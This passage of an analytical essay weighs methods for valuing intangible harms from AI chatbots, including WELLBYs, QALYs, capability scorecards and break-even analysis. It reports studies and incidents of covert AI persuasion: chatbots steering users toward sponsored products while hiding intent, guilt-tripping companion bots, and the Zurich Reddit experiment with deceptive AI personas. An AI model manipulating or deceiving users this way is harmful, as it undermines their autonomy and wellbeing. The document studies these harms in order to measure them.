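Health is only part of how well someone's life is going. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines wellbeing as "about how people feel" and explains how officials can include it when they assess policies. The main measure is a survey question, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

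A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. If a policy raises 100 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years, it produces 100 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's standard value is £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, the midpoint of a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. Parkes, a wellbeing researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. He also proposes a separate unit for children, because economists have had no consistent way to value changes in children's wellbeing.

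The money value of a WELLBY still has some of the problems of asking people what they would pay. *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the Treasury based the top of the range on evidence about willingness to pay and the bottom on the value of a QALY. The paper also recommends a linear conversion, so a fall from 8 to 7 counts the same as a fall from 3 to 2. This treats the answers as an interval scale, although nobody can be sure that people leave equal gaps between the numbers. As with QALYs, an assessor can compare two harms in WELLBYs without using the money value, but the comparison still relies on the gaps being equal.

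The government still supports the general approach. In June 2026, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that the February update to the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for assessing policies, reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

Researchers have already used life satisfaction to study the harm of deception. The consumer organisation Which? used national crime survey data to examine how life satisfaction is linked to being a victim of fraud, because earlier studies did not allow a comparison between the psychological harm and the financial loss. Such a link would not by itself show that fraud lowers life satisfaction, since people who are already unhappy or isolated may be easier to defraud.

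Small effects are a bigger problem when an AI system has many users, because they can add up to a large harm that is still hard to detect. Suppose the companion chatbot's guilt trips lower the life satisfaction of each of its million users by 0.01 points for a year. That adds up to 10,000 WELLBYs, worth about £159 million, or £13 for each of the year's 12 million guilt trips. But if individual answers have a standard deviation of two points, a trial would need about 630,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An ordinary trial would not detect it, and the company could wrongly treat that result as evidence of no harm.

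### Human-impact metrics for machine learning

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, proposes a "Human Impact Scorecard" that combines units like these. The scorecard draws on the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. The report lists 12 capabilities, including bodily health, play, and practical reason, the ability to work out what a good life would be and plan for it. Dignity comes under affiliation, the ability to live with others freely and with their respect.

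An assessor first identifies the goals of the field in which a system will operate, such as medicine or criminal justice. The next steps are to pick the capabilities closest to those goals and find a measure for each one. In one example, an official has to choose between two facial recognition systems for a secure building:

| Capability | Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full life | QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
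| Bodily integrity | Change in how safe people feel | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Affiliation | Discomfort about privacy | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Jenkins and Nericcio conclude that Product A harms privacy much more for a marginal gain in QALYs. The scorecard shows this trade-off, but it doesn't show whether four points of discomfort matter more than 0.4 QALYs. Combining the rows would require another method, which is outside the report's scope, so the scorecard doesn't provide the severity weights that the expected-harm formula needs.

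The report's three cases are lightly fictionalised, so they illustrate the scorecard without testing it on a real decision. Organisations have used the scorecard less than algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers answer questions about a system and receive a risk score. Jenkins and Nericcio criticise these assessments for weighing effects somewhat arbitrarily. CASMI, the centre that funded their work, calls for ways to turn ethical principles into working parts of system development in its *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications*.

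### What health and wellbeing units miss

QALYs and WELLBYs suit AI harms that make people feel worse. If a chatbot causes panic attacks, the Global Burden of Disease study has a weight for anxiety. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to weigh, but an assessor could start from the weight for a similar condition. The Home Office makes such substitutions, sometimes crudely, as when it gives a stab wound the same weight as a broken rib. For victims who develop a drinking problem after a rape, it uses the weight for moderate alcohol use disorder, 0.373. Someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot may lose much less health than that, so the choice of substitute could determine the result.

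These units work badly for manipulation that leaves people content. Suppose a user, Anna, plans to go back to university. Her companion chatbot, which the company has trained to keep people talking, slowly persuades her that her classmates would look down on her and that she is happier at home. She drops the plan. A year later her life satisfaction is still 7, and she has no anxiety or depression, so the loss is zero in both units. If her life satisfaction rises to 8 instead, the manipulation counts as a benefit worth £15,920.

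Such cases may be common among the most serious ones. In the study of Claude conversations, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations favourably.

A related problem is that people often adapt to a lasting loss, so their satisfaction recovers even though the loss remains. Suppose a chatbot turns a user against her friends, leaving her with no friends for ten years. Her life satisfaction falls by two points in the first year, by one in the second, and by 0.2 in each of the next eight. The total loss is 4.6 WELLBYs, compared with 20 if her satisfaction had stayed two points lower throughout.

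Some of that recovery may be real, since a person who makes new friends has lost less than one who stays alone. A good measure should reflect this. But her score would also recover if she had stopped expecting company. Sen has long objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction because people in severe deprivation may learn to want very little. Similarly, a user whom a chatbot insults every day could stop being bothered by the insults.

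Adaptation affects disability weights less because members of the public judge the conditions from descriptions, whether or not they have them. The opposite risk is that people imagine a condition as worse than it is for those who live with it. Adaptation can also shorten the estimated duration of a harm. The Home Office's formula keeps the loss constant until the victim recovers and then sets it to zero, so a person who has only grown used to a harm may count as recovered.

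### Is a contented victim harmed?

Welfarists hold that only wellbeing matters in itself, and many would accept a low score for Anna. On their view, if she is as happy as before and never regrets her choice, it is hard to say what she has lost, and a high weight would reflect an observer's disapproval rather than a harm to her. If staying at home later leaves her poor or lonely, the score will include that harm when it happens. Welfarists can still object to the chatbot, because a system built to keep people talking will probably make many other users worse off.

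But welfarists don't have to measure wellbeing by satisfaction. On a desire-based theory, Anna's life goes worse if she wanted to base her decision on true information and didn't, even if she never finds out. A welfarist who holds this theory could agree that the chatbot harmed her and say that the survey question failed to measure the harm.

On the autonomy view, people have a claim to run their lives by their own reasoning, and feeling content doesn't show that others have respected it. Anna's contentment is poor evidence because the chatbot helped produce it. The philosopher John Christman suggests looking at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person would not reject the process that led to it once she understood it. Anna might be furious to learn that the company had trained the chatbot to keep her talking, while someone whose chatbot had used a similar trick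 to help him stop smoking might not mind.

The welfarist reply is convincing when a guilt trip leads to two pleasant minutes of conversation. It is much weaker in Anna's case, because the chatbot changed the beliefs she uses to judge how her life is going. Her score of 7 depends partly on a false belief about how her classmates would have treated her.

The capabilities approach could record Anna's loss even though she is content, because it measures what people are able to do, not how they feel. Practical reason is the capability closest to what she lost, but none of the scorecard's three worked cases measures it. Researchers could apply Christman's test by telling a sample of users how a chatbot had influenced them and asking whether they still stood by their decisions. If 30% did not, the company would know how often its users rejected the influence, but not how many QALYs to assign to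 each case.

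## Which methods carry over to AI evaluation

Wellbeing units can miss the harm to someone like Anna, who stays content after a chatbot talks her out of her plans. The other methods have weaknesses too, and some matter more for AI than for the courts and agencies that developed them. Someone evaluating a chatbot can put five questions to each method:

1. Does it work before the harm happens?
2. Does it work when the victim is unaware of the harm?
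3. Does it give similar answers when someone repeats it?
4. Does it handle a small harm to very many people?
5. Does it still work if the system changes what people want?

| Method | Before the harm | Unaware victim | Repetition | Small harm, many people | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages awards | Only by borrowing past awards | No | Ratings agree, sums do not | No | Partly |
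| Standing rules | Yes, if violations count | Yes, if violations count | Courts disagree | Count people, not severity | Yes, if violations count |
| Stated preference | Yes | Only after an explanation | Ratios are steadier than sums | Poorly | Only if asked before use |
| Break-even analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the threshold | Yes | Partly |
| Health and wellbeing units | Only with borrowed weights | Only if the victim feels worse | Depends on wording | Add up, but hard to detect | Health partly, satisfaction no |

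Break-even analysis carries over best, mainly because it skips the hardest step, which is judging how bad one event is. An evaluator divides the cost of a fix by the number of events it prevents, and the result is the threshold that the harm of one event must exceed for the fix to be worthwhile. Two evaluators with the same figures will get the same threshold, but they may still disagree about whether the harm exceeds it.

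Damages awards carry over least well to AI evaluation. A victim has to know about the injury and think it is worth suing over, which rules out most small or hidden harms. Jurors whose own wishes are unaffected can judge a chatbot that has changed its user's wishes, but they only hear the case if the user wants to sue.

Rules on standing determine only who counts as harmed, and how well each rule carries over to AI evaluation depends on whom it counts. Evaluators can count violations in test conversations before anyone is hurt, even if no one would notice them. If a rule counts only people with provable distress, evaluators have to wait until people are distressed.

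Health and wellbeing units have one advantage over surveys that ask people to put a price on a harm, because respondents have to know about the harm before they can price it. An experiment with a control group can show that users feel worse even if they have no idea why.

### Whether people notice manipulation by AI

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that unawareness is more than a minor problem, since most participants did not notice when a chatbot was steering them. In the experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% did, yet only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any steering. When the chatbot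 was instructed to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but fewer also noticed the steering (14.6%).

The share of people who notice manipulation depends on how researchers ask. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent, which in some cases covertly pushed a harmful option. The researchers did not ask outright about ulterior motives, and between 8% and 29% of the people with a manipulative agent mentioned signs of one. At least three quarters called the agent helpful. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), the researchers asked participants directly about steering, and only 38.8% failed to guess correctly. The direct question may have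 made some of them suspicious for the first time.

Memory is also unreliable. In the control group of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of people reported seeing a label that identified the chatbot as AI, although nobody had shown them one.

People who notice manipulation may still go along with it. In the 2024 experiment, steering changed choices even among those who guessed its direction. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, gave 150 people two tasks with a chatbot that used scripted tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Eighty per cent never flagged a manipulative reply. One of the four kinds of warning tested, a brief alert when the manipulation occurred, reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%, without making them flag more replies. Each group had only about 30 people,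 so the size of the effect is uncertain, but complaints are clearly a poor measure of influence.

A fuller explanation can have a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw an interface that named the tactics in the chatbot's replies and the motives behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people without this help. Someone who tried an early version described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." Simple labels may have less effect. When Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning and labels.

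Evaluators could use this kind of comparison to measure hidden influence without relying on complaints. If an effect shrinks when people are warned about the tactic, the part that disappears probably depended on their not knowing about it. The estimate would be too high if the warning also made people reject good advice.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people would change their decisions after learning which books were sponsored. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, both before and after they were told. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and by about one point after an ordinary search, a drop that could be chance. Most people who had kept their book kept it again. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, and the outcome harm was probably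 small. The process harm could still be widespread, since people can object to the sales pitch even if they like the book.

The companion chatbot's guilt trips are easier to recognise than a biased recommendation. De Freitas and colleagues showed people a single exchange, and participants rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. One of these tactics, hinting that the user would miss something, did not make participants any keener to quit the app, so people can recognise a tactic as manipulative without minding it enough to leave.

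### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version, a language model guessed each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

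The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 18% of these personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. It also says that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Nobody had asked them, so some may have suspected it without saying so.

The objections came after the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Their post drew about 1,500 comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit considered legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret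 AI Experiment*.

An evaluator who counted only people who complained would have recorded no harm in March and a great deal in late April, although the bots did nothing new in between. The 1,500 comments don't measure the number of victims either, because anyone on the forum could comment, including people no bot had replied to.

The dispute also shows how an official assessment can omit process harm. The university had defended the project by saying that risks such as trauma were minimal, which is a judgement about outcome harm. The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members without asking, which would be a process harm even if nobody suffered trauma. A researcher at Cornell University raised a third concern, that members might no longer trust that they were talking to people. Adding up each person's distress would leave out most of that damage, because it affects the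 forum as a whole.

### When the system changes what people want

Chatbots can change people's preferences without manipulating them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 944 people spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of the human group. Most of that gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger became more willing to choose a human. Before the conversation, about 62% of them had preferred an AI, compared with about 68% of the AI group, whose preferences hardly changed.

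A longer study with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift. In it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (People could choose both.) Among those free to talk about anything, the share choosing AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%, and the share choosing a human fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. Neither share changed much among those assigned non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues relied on a questionnaire and did not track whom people actually turned to. Still, people surveyed about the value of a chatbot could answer differently on the last day than on the first.

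Changed preferences create a less obvious problem for break-even analysis. Much of the cost of removing guilt trips may be lost subscription revenue. If guilt trips keep people subscribed, then the more effective they are, the more revenue the company loses by removing them, and the greater the harm must be to justify removal. An evaluator can avoid this problem by excluding revenue the company earns only because of the manipulation.

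Evaluators can also record people's preferences first and count later choices that contradict them. Suppose a volunteer says she would not share her contacts for less than $10, then talks to a chatbot and shares them for $2. The evaluator can flag that choice without deciding what the contacts are worth. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the count is informative only when compared with the count for a group that talked to a chatbot without a hidden aim.

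### Weighing one million manipulative replies

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot could stop all one million manipulative replies a month for $500,000 a month. The fix is justified if avoiding one manipulative reply is worth more than 50 cents.

The other methods produce totals to compare with that cost. The table separates sourced figures from assumed ones. It uses an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

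| Method | Figure from a source | Assumed input | Monthly total | Per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages, Google verdict | $4.34 per user over about eight years | A month of guilt trips is as bad as a month of secret data collection | $44,000 | 4 cents |
| Health | Weight of 0.03 for mild anxiety, £70,000 per QALY | One reply in 1,000 causes mild anxiety for two months | $455,000 | 46 cents |
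| Stated preference, paying | $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers | Guilt trips are as unwelcome as sponsored answers | $6.5 million | $6.46 |
| Life satisfaction | £15,920 per WELLBY | Guilt trips lower each user's satisfaction by 0.01 points | $17 million | $17 |
| Stated preference, accepting | People demanded 16 times as much to give up privacy as they would pay to keep it | The same ratio applies to guilt trips | $103 million | $103 |
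| Damages, British minimum | £1,300 for the least serious cases | Every reply deserves its own award | $1.7 billion | $1,690 |

The health row takes the 5 QALYs a month from the earlier example and converts their £350,000 value into dollars. The $6.46 comes from Zou, who describes such figures as relative valuations rather than market prices. Standing rules have no row because they give only a count of replies or people, not a value per reply.

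The highest total is about 38,000 times the lowest. Two of the six totals are below $500,000 and four are above, so a company could justify either decision by choosing a method that supports it.

The most important assumption is the share of replies that count as injuries. The total based on the British minimum is about 3,700 times the health estimate. A minimum award is £1,300 and a case of anxiety is valued at £350, so the value per case explains a factor of less than four. The remaining factor of 1,000 arises because the award calculation counts every reply as an injury, while the health estimate counts one in 1,000. More data on awards or anxiety would not settle which share to use. An evaluator who thinks manipulation is harmful whatever its result will choose a share near 100%, and one who counts only outcomes will choose a share near one in 1,000.

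Other assumptions also change the estimates. The two stated-preference totals differ 16-fold depending on whether users must pay to avoid manipulation or the company must pay for their consent. Zou's figure is nearly 150 times the Google verdict, although both cover every user. The two amounts measure different things, since the jury was compensating past users for data collection, while Zou's subscribers were choosing next month's plan.

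Working backwards from the 50-cent threshold can turn some of these assumptions into research questions. In health terms, the fix is justified if more than about one reply in 910 causes two months of mild anxiety. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing users who see the guilt trips with users who don't. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, "You're leaving already?" kept people for an average of 27 extra seconds. If lost time were the only harm, users' time would have to be worth about $66 an hour to justify the fix.

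Life satisfaction is less useful here. The fix would be justified if guilt trips lowered the average user's score by more than 0.0003 points out of 10. If answers vary as much as in the earlier example, a trial would need roughly 750 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

### What to report instead of one total

An evaluator could start by reporting process harm and outcome harm separately. For the companion chatbot, the process harm would be one million manipulative replies to ten million goodbyes, broken down by tactic, with the error rate of the person or model that counted them. Outcome harm would include the extra time users spent, any rise in anxiety compared with a control group, and the share of users who would reverse a decision once they knew about the influence.

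A single total can hide a change in one of these. Suppose the company halves the number of manipulative replies but switches from complaints that the user is leaving too soon to hints that the user will miss something. If users respond as they did in the experiment, the extra time they spend would still rise by about 50%, from about 7,500 hours a month to about 11,400.

Severity ratings should be reported with their spread. A panel of 30 or more people could privately rate each kind of reply alongside a few standard cases. Suppose guilt trips get a median rating of 1 out of 6, with the middle 80% of ratings between 0 and 2, and mocking replies get a median of 4, with the middle 80% between 1 and 6. The medians alone wouldn't show how much raters disagree about mockery. Adding raters would make the medians more stable but wouldn't remove that disagreement.

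When a decision requires weights, the evaluator can report the result for a range of them. Suppose the evaluator keeps the earlier range, in which one mocking reply is as bad as 50 to 5,000 guilt trips, and the company is considering two new versions of the chatbot:

| Version | Guilt trips a month | Mocking replies a month | Compared with the current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | – |
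| A | 400,000 | 1,500 | Better at any weight |
| B | 400,000 | 3,000 | Better only if one mocking reply is less bad than 600 guilt trips |

The company can choose A over the current version without deciding on an exact weight. For B, the tipping point of 600 is inside the range, so the evaluator should report that the comparison is undecided and depends on the weight.

Some harms require a limit that no benefit may offset. The company might decide that the chatbot must never use guilt on someone who shows signs of a crisis, however many subscriptions that would save. It would also need a way to detect breaches. If a model acting as judge wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies, it would report 40,000 false breaches for every million of them, so people would have to review at least a sample of the flagged replies. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but users and regulators can see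 and debate a limit more easily than a weight inside a formula.

These forms of reporting work best when the evaluator first rejects any version that breaks a limit, then uses break-even analysis for fixes whose value is clearly above or below the threshold. The evaluator then needs weights only for the remaining decisions, which may be few.

### The risk that unpriced harms get ignored

Carson warned that leaving environmental damage out of a calculation usually means treating it as zero, and the same applies to intangible harms from AI. An executive who sees a $500,000 cost next to a page of ratings and ranges may remember only the cost. OpenAI has no capability tiers for manipulation, which somewhat supports this worry, although the difficulty of measuring manipulation could also explain their absence.

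Putting a price on a harm does not guarantee that it will get attention, though. A company that wanted to keep the guilt trips could choose the 4-cent figure and record a harm of $44,000, too little to justify spending $500,000 to prevent it. That might be worse than having no figure, because the company could present its choice of method as a measurement.

A break-even threshold also shows the harm alongside the cost of the fix. To reject the fix, someone at the company would have to state under their own name that avoiding a guilt trip is worth less than 50 cents. Users, regulators and colleagues could then ask why. A limit is even harder to overlook, because breaking it blocks the release.

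This reply depends on someone outside the product team reading the report and having the power to act on it. It is also less convincing for a developer with 50 kinds of harm and the staff to fix only five. That developer has to rank them, and a harm with no weight will probably end up last. Provisional weights are then better than none, provided the developer publishes the range of weights and shows which of the five choices would change within it.
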